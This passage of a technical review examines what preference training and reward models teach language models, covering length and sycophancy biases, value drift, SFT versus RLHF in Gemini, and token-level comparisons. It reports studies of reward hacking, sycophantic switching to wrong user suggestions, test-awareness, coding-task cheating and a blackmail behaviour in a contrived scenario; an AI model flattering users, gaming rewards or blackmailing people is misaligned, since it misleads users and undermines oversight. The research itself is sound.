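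Replacing human raters with a model does not necessarily remove that pressure. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted a reward model to the preferences of Gemma, which judged responses by Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models. The fitted model gave sycophancy a positive weight, even though the constitution explicitly discourages it. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on questions they had answered correctly. They switched to a user's wrong suggestion between 12% and 87% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark.

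### What the reward model adds

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) compared two versions of a small reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant to see what a reward model learns from human labels. One version was trained on three datasets, and the other on those plus the 160,800 pairs in HH-RLHF. GPT-4 Turbo labelled each response for 19 features. Two were the intended targets, helpfulness and harmlessness, and the other 17, including eloquence and positive sentiment, were potential side effects.

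Their first measure, feature imprint, is how many points a feature adds to the reward when the other features stay the same. Training on HH-RLHF raised the imprint of harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09 and lowered that of eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81. This is evidence that the reward model learned something about the intended content. Refusal was a separate feature in the regression, so the rise in harmlessness is unlikely to come only from a preference for stock refusals. But the result depends on GPT-4 Turbo's labels, and some labels changed when Revel and colleagues used a different labelling model.

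The second measure, alignment resistance, is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the rejected response higher. It fell from 43% in the earlier version to 26% in the later one. That 26% is made up of 18% of pairs that both versions got wrong and 8% that only the later version got wrong. Some of these may be errors in the human labels. GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness in 73% of all pairs. Where it found a difference, it agreed with the rater on 86% of the pairs that both versions got right, but on only 34% of those that both got wrong. The later version's 74% agreement with raters is also close to the 73% agreement between InstructGPT's contractors, although their task and data were different.

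For the third measure, robustness, another language model rewrote a random 1% of the pairs to change their tone but keep their meaning. Revel and colleagues analysed the pairs whose helpfulness and harmlessness labels stayed the same. The reward model's agreement with the human choice fell from 74% to 71%. Sentiment was the only feature with a statistically significant effect. When rewriting made the preferred response less positive, the odds that the reward model would switch to favouring the rejected response rose by 13%. Making the rejected response more positive had a similar effect.

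Rewriting can also separate form from content more directly. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, the researchers took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrite the result to remove the exaggeration. Because both versions were rewritten, traces of the rewriting process should not affect the comparison. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority verdict with the verdicts of three commercial language models and four reward models trained on Skywork, a public preference dataset.

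The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The reward models disagreed with it more than 50% of the time on vagueness and jargon, but about 15% of the time on list structure. Averaged over the five features, people slightly disliked versions with more of a feature (a correlation of −0.12 with their choices), while the reward models favoured them (+0.36). On sycophancy, the reward models chose the exaggerated version about as often as people did, around 50% of the time, whereas the commercial judges chose it 75 to 85% of the time.

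Some of these preferences may have come from the training data. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs, raters chose the structured response 65.5% of the time when only one response was structured, and the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one contained it. When each feature was isolated, the correlation with human choices fell for jargon but rose for structure. Raters may have liked structure for its own sake, while jargon tended to accompany something else they valued, such as expertise. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest another possibility, that people notice a feature more when it is the main difference between two responses.

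### How much the opening reveals

A reward model scores the complete response, but much of the information that predicts which response is preferred appears early. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) kept only the opening of every response in several datasets, along with the original preference labels. They trained reward models on these fragments and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs with a known better answer.

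| Share of each response kept | Skywork | UltraFeedback | Human-written Reddit responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75.9% | 73.9% | 70.1% |
| 50% | 75.9% | 73.3% | 70.6% |
| 40% | 76.4% | 71.9% | 69.9% |
| 25% | 69.9% | 63.6% | 67.1% |

The Reddit result shows that the effect is not limited to text generated by language models. Results with DPO were similar. After adjustment for length, a model trained on half-responses won 25.2% of comparisons against a standard opponent, and one trained on full responses won 24.9%. But the model had already won 21.5% before this training, so even full responses added only 3.4 percentage points, which left little improvement for half-responses to lose.

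Training the reward model on Skywork responses cut to 40% of their length barely changed its overall score, but its accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 81% to 70%, while its accuracy on reasoning rose from 70% to 81%. The model had therefore learned something different from the shortened responses than from the full ones.

The opening of a response can reveal a lot about its form, including whether it refuses, begins with a heading or flatters the user, but it can also contain the answer. In a separate test on UltraFeedback's truthfulness labels, reward models were right 85% of the time when trained on full responses and 81% when trained on the first fifth, but only 64% when trained on the first tenth. Truncated responses also still differ in length, because half of a long response is longer than half of a short one. The experiment therefore shows that much of the signal is early in the response,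 but not whether it concerns form or content.

Qi and colleagues also compared a DPO-trained model with its reference model token by token, and found that the two differed most in the early tokens and less after that. They warn that preference training may align little more than the beginning of a response. But the later similarity could also arise because both models are continuing the same opening. Once a response has begun by denying that the sea makes the sky blue, the reference model would probably also continue with the correct physics. Changing a few early tokens can therefore change the content of everything that follows. The trained model may also depend on those tokens, in which case a prompt that leads to an unusual opening would undo the effect of training.

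### Values from the base model

Some of what a reward model favours comes from neither the raters nor the responses they compared. The differences between Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models in the previous section are an example. To measure them, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* had each of ten leading reward models score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The question had 54 versions, half of which asked for the worst thing. The analysis used word lists from psychology, with words about agency, such as "success" and "skills", and words about communion, such as "love" and "friends".

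When the question asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. The differences were about 0.4 standard deviations, a medium effect by the usual convention. The ten highest-scoring answers included, on average, five communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for Llama-based models.

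The same split appeared in the probabilities that the underlying Llama and Gemma models gave to these words, even before any training as assistants, so it may not come only from differences in the data that developers used to train the reward models. The researchers trained new reward models from small Llama and Gemma models, using identical data and settings. With 77,000 Skywork comparisons, the gap narrowed over the first third of training and then stopped shrinking. About 100,000 comparisons from a larger dataset largely removed it, although reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both. The lasting gap mentioned in the previous section was in reward models whose training was designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may also have helped preserve its values.

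One-word answers are an artificial test, and the study did not measure how much of the bias carries over to a policy. It does show that identical human judgments can produce rewards that differ in ways none of the raters chose.

### Whether ratings contain stable preferences

So far, human labels have been the standard for judging reward models. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question that standard in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They draw on survey research from the 1960s, which found that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes, because the respondents had no settled opinion to report. Other answers reflect preferences that people construct on the spot from whatever the wording or context brings to mind.

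Ghafouri and colleagues first looked in PRISM for cases where one person had rated very similar exchanges more than once on a 100-point scale. In 136 of 683 such pairs, the two scores differed by at least 15 points. One rater gave the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a standard greeting, scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Among 44 inconsistent cases with identical text, the researchers classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. These cases were selected for inconsistency, so the proportions don't apply to ratings in general.

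In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. Three pairs of prompts had the same meaning but different wording. The same person's ratings of the two versions were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

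The less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the other half, so averaging over many raters may not remove such errors as it would if they were random. Excluding highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Part of the link between consistency and harm scores may come from how people use the scale, since someone who gives nearly every prompt a very high score has little room to be inconsistent. The difference in scores also does not show that the more consistent raters were right.

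The evidence is also indirect, because PluriHarms raters scored single prompts, while most reward models are trained on choices between two responses, which may be easier to make. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. They did not test whether filtering out inconsistent raters improves a reward model. Their results matter most for contested judgments about harm, politics or tone, where a reward model that predicts the labels well might be reproducing the effects of wording.

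### When form is part of what people want

Some preferences for style are reasonable. Headings help a reader find the relevant part of a long answer, and numbered steps are easier to follow while cooking or repairing something. In the rewriting experiment, people and reward models agreed more on list structure than on any other feature, even though the two versions were meant to have the same content. Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to reduce the biases by adding training pairs in which the rejected response had an exaggerated feature. Overall disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but disagreement on structure rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, because the reward models had not been overvaluing structure. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) raises the related concern that correcting a single bias can redirect optimisation towards others.

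The value of a style depends on the reader and the task. Movva and colleagues found that the choice between paragraphs and lists divided Community Alignment's raters more than any other feature. Raters preferred lists on average, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of conciseness, which readers may value more in a summary than in a story. A reward model that had learned this preference would adjust its scores to the task, while one that had learned only "shorter is better" would favour short answers for both. Evidence that raters like a certain form therefore doesn't show which of these a reward model has learned.

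### From the audit to the policy

Most of these audits find correlations in data that was not designed to separate causes. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe what causal conclusions would require. The data must include the relevant combinations of features, such as answers that are both complete and short, which are rare, and no unrecorded factor can influence both the responses people see and the ones they prefer. The second condition easily fails when raters write their own prompts. Medical experts, for example, ask specialised questions, receive technical answers and may also like such answers more than other people do. A reward model trained on their choices could overestimate how much the public likes jargon. Controlled rewriting avoids some of these problems, but only for the features that researchers choose to change.

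What a policy does depends on the reference model and the KL penalty as well as the reward, so even a causal account of the reward would not determine it. A reward for lists could teach a policy either to use lists everywhere or to use them where they help the reader. Movva and colleagues swapped the labels on LMArena's refusals and measured the change in a reward model's choices. Finding out whether a policy trained on that reward would recognise a harmful request in an unfamiliar form would require training the policy and testing it.

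## Experiments that change the reward or the training stage

Researchers can test what a reward teaches by training two policies that differ only in their reward, and what a training stage contributes by comparing a model before and after it. In the best-known experiment on the reward, from 2023, researchers replaced the learned reward with a simple function of response length.

### A reward for length alone

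In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) first ran ordinary RLHF on models with 7 billion parameters in three settings. WebGPT uses human comparisons of long answers to questions, Stack uses preferences inferred from upvotes on technical answers, and RLCD uses dialogue responses that a language model was prompted to make either helpful or unhelpful. PPO made responses longer in all three settings, most of all on WebGPT, where the average rose from 100 to 230 tokens.

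To find out how much of the increase in reward came with the extra length, Singhal and colleagues sorted responses into groups 20 tokens wide and compared average rewards before and after PPO within each group:

non-length gain = Σ (n_b / N) × (mean reward after PPO − mean reward before PPO, in group b)

Here n_b is the number of responses in group b, from before and after training combined, and N is the total number of responses. Suppose that 100-token responses score 0 and 200-token responses score 1, both before and after training. A policy that moves from 100 to 200 tokens gains 1 point of reward, but its non-length gain is 0. In the real runs, the non-length gain was 2% of the total reward gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. Responses on Stack were already close to the length limit before PPO, so there was less reward to gain from making them longer.

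On WebGPT and Stack, few responses from before training were as long as those after it, so the comparisons within groups rest on limited data. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with triple the KL penalty, which kept responses on WebGPT much closer to their original length. The shares were then 15%, 19% and 57%. The measure also counts as a length gain any improvement from things that tend to come with length, such as more correct facts.

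The next experiment removed the learned reward altogether. The new reward was

1 − | length / L − 1 |

where L is a target length, set at 156 tokens for WebGPT. A response of 156 tokens earns 1, and one of 78 or 234 tokens earns 0.5, whatever it says. The KL penalty stayed in place. For comparison, Singhal and colleagues also sampled eight responses from the SFT model and kept the longest. The table gives each method's win rate against the SFT model, with the average number of tokens in brackets.

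| Method | WebGPT | RLCD | Stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | 58% (230) | 63% (94) | 58% (257) |
| Length-only reward | 56% (118) | 64% (98) | 59% (252) |
| Length-only reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 51% (163) | 58% (248) |
| Longest of eight SFT responses | 48% (141) | 52% (117) | 57% (249) |

A reward based only on length thus did almost as well as one learned from preferences. The judges were language models prompted to imitate human annotators, and Singhal and colleagues warn that such judges may favour long responses. Such a bias could have helped both kinds of training, but it cannot be the whole explanation. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight responses were longer than those from the length-only policy but did worse.

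Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty caused the difference. Repetitive padding is improbable under the reference model, so a policy that has to write more while staying close to that model may learn to write more descriptive answers. Alternatively, the longest of eight samples may often be a rambling outlier. In either case, rewarding a response pattern seems to have changed content as well, so better content after RLHF is weak evidence that the reward measured content.

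Singhal and colleagues traced most of the length bias to the reward models. In WebGPT, the longer response won only 56% of comparisons, but the reward model's scores for eight responses to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.72 with length. The reward models had learned little from most training pairs and gave the two responses nearly equal scores. When they made confident predictions, right or wrong, they mostly favoured the longer response.

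Singhal and colleagues showed that removing pairs from the data until longer and shorter responses won equally often could avoid this outcome. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On Stack, it fell from 70% to 61.9%, but the policy trained with that reward model wrote responses of 148 tokens, shorter than the SFT model's. The judges preferred these to ordinary RLHF's 257-token responses 57% of the time. The Stack comparisons evidently contained something besides length that a reward model could learn once length no longer predicted the winner.

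### Length correction since 2023

Later work corrects for length either in the reward model or while training the policy. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) found that a constant penalty per token fits the bias poorly. In their reward models, scores rose almost linearly with length up to about 100 tokens and then levelled off. They trained a small network to predict the reward from length alone, then trained the reward model so that its scores were uncorrelated with that prediction.

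Zhao and colleagues' results show that overall accuracy can hide a length bias. An ordinary reward model built on Qwen2.5-7B was right on 81% of test pairs in which people preferred the longer response, but only 57% of those in which they preferred the shorter one. After the correction, the figures were 74% and 66%, while overall accuracy stayed at about 70%. Zhao and colleagues then used each reward model to label pairs for DPO. With the corrected model's labels, average response length fell from 254 to 174 tokens, and the length-adjusted win rate rose from 58.6% to 62.2%. They acknowledge that people may truly prefer detailed answers, in which case removing all correlation with length would remove part of that preference.

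In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used a more general method, which penalises a reward model if the distribution of its scores differs between groups of responses, such as short and long ones. They also tested it on a planted cue, the phrase "Yes, you are right", which opened the preferred response in 80% of training pairs and the rejected response in the other 20%. After PPO with an ordinary reward model, on 93% of test prompts all 50 sampled responses contained the phrase. That share fell to 63% when the penalty compared scores across all responses, and to 20% when it compared them separately among preferred and among rejected responses.

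The separate comparison makes sense for these data because the preferred responses were the correct ones and usually contained the phrase. Even a perfect reward for correctness would therefore correlate with the phrase, and forcing the reward to be independent of the phrase across all responses would penalise some of the reward for being correct. The policy's remaining use of the phrase may come from SFT, which trained the policy on the preferred responses and so taught it the phrase before any reward was applied.

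Other methods leave the reward model alone and change how the policy learns from it. Many use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to each prompt and calculates each response's advantage by comparing its reward with the group's average. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, argue against simply subtracting a length penalty from the reward, because the policy can then improve its score by writing less, however poor the result. They multiply instead:

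adjusted reward = reward / (1 + α × length / average length in the group)

where α sets the strength of the correction. A response with a reward of 0 gains nothing from being short, while a good response gains more. In their experiments, subtracting a penalty lowered the task reward at every strength they tried, whereas the multiplied version let it keep rising. When they trained Qwen3-8B with the adjusted reward, it made the same gains in reward as under ordinary GRPO while using far fewer tokens. Its responses grew moderately at first, and the correction then curbed their length as the policy improved.

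Adjusting the reward for some responses can change how training treats others in the same group. Suppose the average reward is 0.50 and one response earns 0.52, so training makes it more probable. If bonuses for shorter responses raise the average to 0.55, training makes that same response less probable, although its quality and reward have not changed. Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, applied Li and colleagues' method to stored responses and found that the method reversed the sign of about 12% of advantages when rewards were continuous, but only 0.3% when rewards were converted to pass or fail.

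Weng and colleagues calculate advantages from quality alone and then add a bonus only for short responses that already have a positive advantage. The table shows average scores over three benchmarks, with average token counts in brackets.

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Reward for quality only | With the length bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 20.5 (3,792) | 32.0 (4,207) | 32.3 (2,845) |
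| GLM-4.7-Flash | 43.0 (6,571) | 60.3 (7,199) | 60.0 (4,904) |

Earlier methods, including Li and colleagues' own, kept only 68 to 76% of the improvement at a similar length. So in these models, reinforcement learning with a learned reward produced gains that did not depend on writing more, unlike most of the gains on WebGPT in 2023. But the token counts include the models' reasoning before they answer, so the answers themselves may have shortened less.

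The quality-only reward raised GLM-4.7-Flash's creative writing score from 47.5 to 80.6, but its score on IFBench, a test of following instructions, fell from 53.0 to 40.1. Length correction did not reverse that loss, so the cause must be either a response pattern other than length or a real conflict between the reward and the instructions.

Removing one bias can also create another. *Reward Bias Substitution* trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO while subtracting a penalty for each token. At the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's expressed confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels. One likely reason is that hedging takes words, so a model penalised for length drops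 its qualifications. The multiplicative correction might have avoided some of the harm, but the experiment did not include it.

Checking only the reward model would miss this kind of failure. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that no test on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere, because the result also depends on which responses the policy later produces. It surveyed 30 published corrections, and none came with enough information about the trained policy to rule this out. *One Bias After Another* found that length bias persisted in two reward models whose developers had trained them to avoid it, with correlations of about 0.27 and 0.37 between length and reward.

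### Value Drifts

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) measured the stances that models expressed on topics such as abortion and immigration at checkpoints throughout SFT and preference training. The researchers took 550 value-laden questions from PRISM, 50 on each of 11 topics, and sampled five responses to each question. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each response supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic, and the researchers averaged these probabilities. An increase of 0.10 in support is therefore a rise of 10 percentage points in the average probability. Two of the researchers checked 100 of GPT-4o's classifications and agreed with 92% of them.

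Researchers trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on one of two SFT datasets: WildChat, which contains real conversations between people and a chatbot, or Alpaca, which contains synthetic instructions and answers. Neither dataset was meant to teach political views. With WildChat, the neutral share of the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's responses on immigration rose by 0.38, and almost all of the change came in the first 9% of training. With Alpaca, the neutral share barely changed and the supportive share rose by 0.15. These shifts match the data, in which 72% of the relevant WildChat responses were neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca responses were supportive.

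Even "early" in training, at the 9% point, the model has seen about 69,000 examples, far more than the 1,000 in LIMA, because the full run makes three passes through about 256,000 examples.

Bhatia and colleagues then continued training on two standard preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, using PPO, DPO and SimPO. SimPO has no reference model and only requires the preferred response to lead by a fixed margin. The resulting changes were substantial on some topics, although Bhatia and colleagues describe them as minimal. The table shows the results with UltraFeedback.

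| Topic | Method | Support | Neutral | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | PPO | +0.05 | −0.05 | +0.01 |
| Abortion | DPO | +0.07 | −0.13 | +0.06 |
| Abortion | SimPO | +0.11 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| Immigration | PPO | +0.11 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| Immigration | DPO | +0.02 | −0.12 | +0.10 |
| Immigration | SimPO | +0.18 | −0.17 | −0.01 |
| Climate change | PPO | +0.20 | −0.18 | −0.01 |
| Climate change | DPO | +0.01 | −0.10 | +0.10 |
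| Climate change | SimPO | +0.27 | −0.24 | −0.03 |

The study counts the shift of 0.15 that Alpaca produced on immigration as an effect of SFT. A shift of 0.27 is larger, so "smaller than the largest SFT shifts" would be a fairer description than "minimal".

The neutral share fell in every row. DPO moved responses on abortion towards support and opposition about equally, which looks more like a loss of neutrality than a change of view. Preference training may have taught the models to answer directly, a response pattern that raters in several datasets favour. Something else may have determined which side the models took.

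Bhatia and colleagues attribute the limited effect to the content of the comparisons. In both datasets, the preferred and rejected responses to a prompt usually express nearly the same values and differ more in tone, wording or length. In the terms of Movva and colleagues' audit, such data can barely measure a preference for one stance over another.

To test this explanation, they created a dataset in which the preferred and rejected responses expressed widely different values. A larger model wrote two responses to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. One version of the dataset always marked the supporting response as preferred, and the other always marked the opposing response. If the standard algorithms could not change a model's stances, training on either version should have had little effect.

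The outcome depended on the algorithm. When supporting responses were preferred, DPO shifted the small Llama model's stance on immigration by 0.53 towards support, compared with 0.15 for SimPO. PPO produced almost no change in either version. When opposing responses were preferred, DPO moved the model towards opposition, but opposition did not become its main stance.

The odds formula for the ideal policy predicts that asymmetry. Multiplying the odds of a stance by 10 raises its probability from 50% to 91%, but from 5% to only 34%.

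PPO's result is harder to explain. Bhatia and colleagues attribute it to the KL penalty, and a smaller β did allow larger changes. But PPO had increased support on immigration by 0.11 with the ordinary UltraFeedback data, where the gap in values was much narrower. The reward model may be partly responsible, if it failed to distinguish between the stances. Their test of β in DPO is also hard to interpret because they associate a smaller β with staying closer to the reference model, when it usually allows the model to move further away.

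The experiment shows that preference training can change the stances a model expresses when the comparisons contrast those stances clearly. But the training prompts came from the same 11 topics as the test questions, so a model could have learned a separate stance for each topic rather than a general value.

### Gemini with and without its later training

*Value Drifts* used small models that academic researchers trained on public data. *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*, an informal 2026 research update from Google DeepMind, reports a similar comparison for two commercial models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. An interpretability team applied SFT to the pretrained-only version of each model, using Gemini's own data mixture. The team then compared the resulting models with the production versions, which had also been through later stages such as reinforcement learning.

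Some tests presented the model with moral dilemmas and measured how often it made the wrong decision or appeared to realise it was being tested. Others measured how often it refused harmless requests or complied with harmful ones. In a programming task, the model had to speed up an algorithm, and a second model checked whether it had cheated. The team also ran both versions on 50,000 anonymised prompts from real users and searched the responses for unwanted behaviour.

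The SFT-only and production versions of Gemini behaved very similarly throughout. Google DeepMind concludes that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties come from the combination of pretraining and SFT. The team had expected otherwise and now regards SFT as a promising stage for changing behaviour. SFT also lets a developer include reasons in the examples, which a bare comparison does not.

The team cautions that the result may not apply to other model families or future versions of Gemini. It also notes that many of the problems flagged in the user data were probably false alarms. If so, similar rates could partly reflect the classifier making the same mistakes on both versions.

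One reader of the post asked whether "SFT" meant only training on ordinary example responses, or also later steps that use imitation, such as training a model to reproduce its own behaviour under special instructions. Another suggested that Google's reinforcement learning for safety might be weak, so a company that put more effort into it could get a different result. The comparison also does not separate the effects of SFT from those of pretraining, and similar scores on safety tests do not show whether the later stages changed style, accuracy or skill at long tasks.

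### Examples written by trained models

Both studies give SFT a large role, but SFT examples can reflect another model's preference training. The assistant responses in WildChat came from GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had already trained on human preferences. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that models trained on WildChat became more neutral because GPT-3.5 tends to give neutral answers. Such a model can acquire a habit that raters once rewarded, even if it was never trained on comparisons itself.

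The same may be true of Gemini. Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, reports that the SFT data included rollouts, which are model-generated responses. Removing rollouts with undesirable properties was often surprisingly ineffective. The SFT-only version of Gemini kept what the team calls "hereditary traits", including expressions of negative emotion, confusion about the date and blackmail in a highly contrived scenario. If the models that wrote the rollouts had been through reinforcement learning, a model trained on them could resemble the production version for that reason alone.

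These experiments therefore show the stage at which a particular model acquired a behaviour, but not necessarily the kind of training that first produced it. To separate the two, researchers would need to run SFT on examples that no preference-trained model had written, like the human-written ones for InstructGPT, and repeat the measurements after each stage. If the large shifts in stance still came during SFT, imitation itself would be the cause. If they came only during training on comparisons, the original SFT results would partly reflect the preference training of the models that wrote the examples.

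### Ranking responses and producing them

Another finding seems to suggest that preference training has failed to teach models even the preferences in its data. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, tested whether trained models gave a higher probability to the response people preferred than to the one they rejected. Most open models trained with RLHF or DPO did so on fewer than 60% of pairs in common datasets, where guessing would give 50%. On one dataset, four such models, including Llama 2 7B Chat, scored 40 to 42%, or 53 to 54% after adjustment for length.

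Length matters because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Each additional token lowers it, and preferred responses are often longer. Twenty extra tokens with an average probability of 0.37 each make a response about 485 million times less probable.

DPO does little to reverse such a ranking, because it rewards change relative to the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives the rejected response 485 million times the probability of the preferred one, 73% of raters chose the preferred response, and β is 0.1. A perfectly trained policy has an implied reward gap of 1, which matches the 73% exactly and multiplies the odds of the preferred response by e^10, or about 22,000. The policy still gives the rejected response about 22,000 times the probability of the preferred one.

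Chen and colleagues prove that if the rejected response starts out e^c times as probable as the preferred one, DPO corrects the ranking only when the loss on that pair falls to −log σ(βc) or below. In this example c is 20, so the loss would have to fall from 0.69 at the start of training to 0.13. By then the pair would have little influence on the parameters, because the weight on its updates would have dropped from 0.5 to 0.12.

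In practice, training stops well before most of a model's rankings of responses change. Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF with DPO. In the Pythia model, the gap in implied reward between preferred and rejected responses grew steadily, but when the loss on held-out data was at its lowest, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model had ranked wrongly. How a trained model ranked two responses depended mostly on the reference model.

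Chen and colleagues also calculated the ranking accuracy that perfect training would achieve, given the share of raters who preferred each response. It was above 90% for most of the models they examined. The models' actual accuracy was much lower, which shows that training is far from optimal. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because the calculation had to assume a share just below 100% when every rater agreed, and a handful of raters can agree by chance.

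These results don't show that the trained models write worse responses. Suppose a model explains the colour of the sky correctly 95% of the time, in millions of different wordings. Any particular long, correct explanation may still be less probable than one short, false sentence that the model produces once in a thousand attempts. Ranking accuracy compares two fixed texts that the model may never write, whereas a user sees responses sampled from the whole distribution.

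Chen and colleagues tracked both ranking accuracy and win rate while training Pythia 2.8B with DPO. A GPT-4 judge assessed the model's own responses to 500 training prompts to determine the win rate. Both measures improved early in training. As the parameters moved further from their starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell, even though the loss on held-out data was still decreasing. Chen and colleagues suspect that pushing the preferred and rejected responses further apart eventually damages the writing ability the model acquired in pretraining. They use ranking accuracy to study how the algorithms work and do not recommend it as a measure of model quality.

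## Comparing responses before and after training

Researchers can take a response that a trained model wrote and check, at each token, what the base model would have written instead. Most such comparisons were attempts to test the superficial alignment hypothesis.

### A thousand examples

The hypothesis is that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining" and that later training teaches it which formats to use with people. Zhou and colleagues tested whether a small set of good examples would therefore be enough by training a 65-billion-parameter LLaMa base model on 1,000 examples, without human comparisons. They took 750 examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, wrote 200 themselves, and took 50 from an existing dataset. The prompts varied, but the responses shared a style.

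Crowd workers compared the model's responses to 300 new prompts with those of five other models. They rated its response as equal or better 43% of the time against GPT-4, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback. They preferred GPT-4's response in the other 57% of cases. The comparison with DaVinci003 suggests that imitation can please raters as much as preference training does, but it doesn't suggest that both teach the same thing.

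Thirteen of the examples fully or partly declined a harmful request and explained why. The model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and it was more likely to fail when the intent was implicit. One would expect these results if the model had learned what a refusal looks like but not reliably when to refuse.

### Ranking the assistant's tokens under the base model

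In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) looked for the effects of training in the responses themselves. They first had an assistant model answer a prompt, always choosing its most probable token. For each position in the answer, they gave the base model the prompt and the answer so far, then checked where the assistant's next token ranked among the base model's predictions. They called a position unshifted if the token ranked first, marginal if second or third, and shifted if lower.

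Across 1,000 prompts, 77.7% of the positions in responses from Llama 2 7B Chat were unshifted, 14.5% were marginal and 7.8% were shifted. Shifted tokens were often words such as "Thank", "However", "Remember", "sorry" and "cannot". Shifts were most common near the start of a response, and words that carried the facts were mostly unshifted.

One of the prompts asked who created Superman. The assistant began with "Thank you for asking!", named Jerry Siegel and Joe Shuster, and described them as "two American comic book artists and writers". After "comic book", the two models gave these probabilities:

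| Next token | Base model | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| artists | 13.2% | 48.4% |
| writers | 58.2% | 45.4% |
| cre (as in "creators") | 16.4% | 3.3% |
| authors | 6.0% | 2.8% |

The base model ranked "artists" third, so the position is marginal. It would probably have written "writers", which is also true, and the change makes little difference to the answer.

Like Qi and colleagues' token-by-token comparison, this comparison makes the two models look more alike than they are when each writes alone, because the base model continues text that the assistant has already written. Once that text contains "Jerry", the base model may well continue with "Siegel". Only the assistant's prompt included an instruction to be helpful, honest and safe, so some shifts may come from that instruction and not from training.

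Nor do these counts isolate the effect of human ratings. Lin and colleagues found similar shifted tokens in two assistants trained only with SFT. To separate the stages, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured how many plausible next tokens a model chooses among on average:

branching factor = exp( H / N )

where H is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the model's distribution over whole responses and N is their length in tokens. A value of 4 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. On a story-writing task, the branching factor of one publicly released series of models fell from 4.05 to 2.35 during SFT, then to 2.17 with either DPO or PPO. In OLMo 2, an open family of models, SFT caused the larger drop at 7 billion parameters (42% against 21% for DPO), but DPO caused the larger drop at 13 billion (26% against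 15%).

A model may choose from a narrower range of tokens after training because it always uses the same opening or because it has stopped giving false answers. The narrowing alone therefore does not show what training selected for.

### How one token can reverse an answer

Counting positions gives every token equal weight, but some tokens determine what the rest of the response says. The change in the probability of a whole response is the sum of the changes at each token, measured in logarithms:

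log[ π(y|x) / π_base(y|x) ] = Σ log[ π(y_t|x, y_<t) / π_base(y_t|x, y_<t) ]

A large difference at one token can account for the whole sum of differences across a response. Suppose a user asks whether the sky gets its colour from the sea. The base model begins with "Yes" 60% of the time and "No" 35% of the time, while the trained model begins with "Yes" 3% of the time and "No" 95%. Given the same first word, both models continue in the same way. Under Lin and colleagues' classification, a 60-token response beginning with "No" from the trained model would have one marginal position and 59 unshifted ones, yet it would contradict the base model's most likely answer.

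A reward for accuracy alone could produce this pattern. The odds of "No" against "Yes" rise by a factor of about 54, which is almost exactly what ideal training gives when accurate answers earn 1 point more than inaccurate ones and β is 0.25. So the formula for the ideal policy does not imply that a change in content must affect many tokens.

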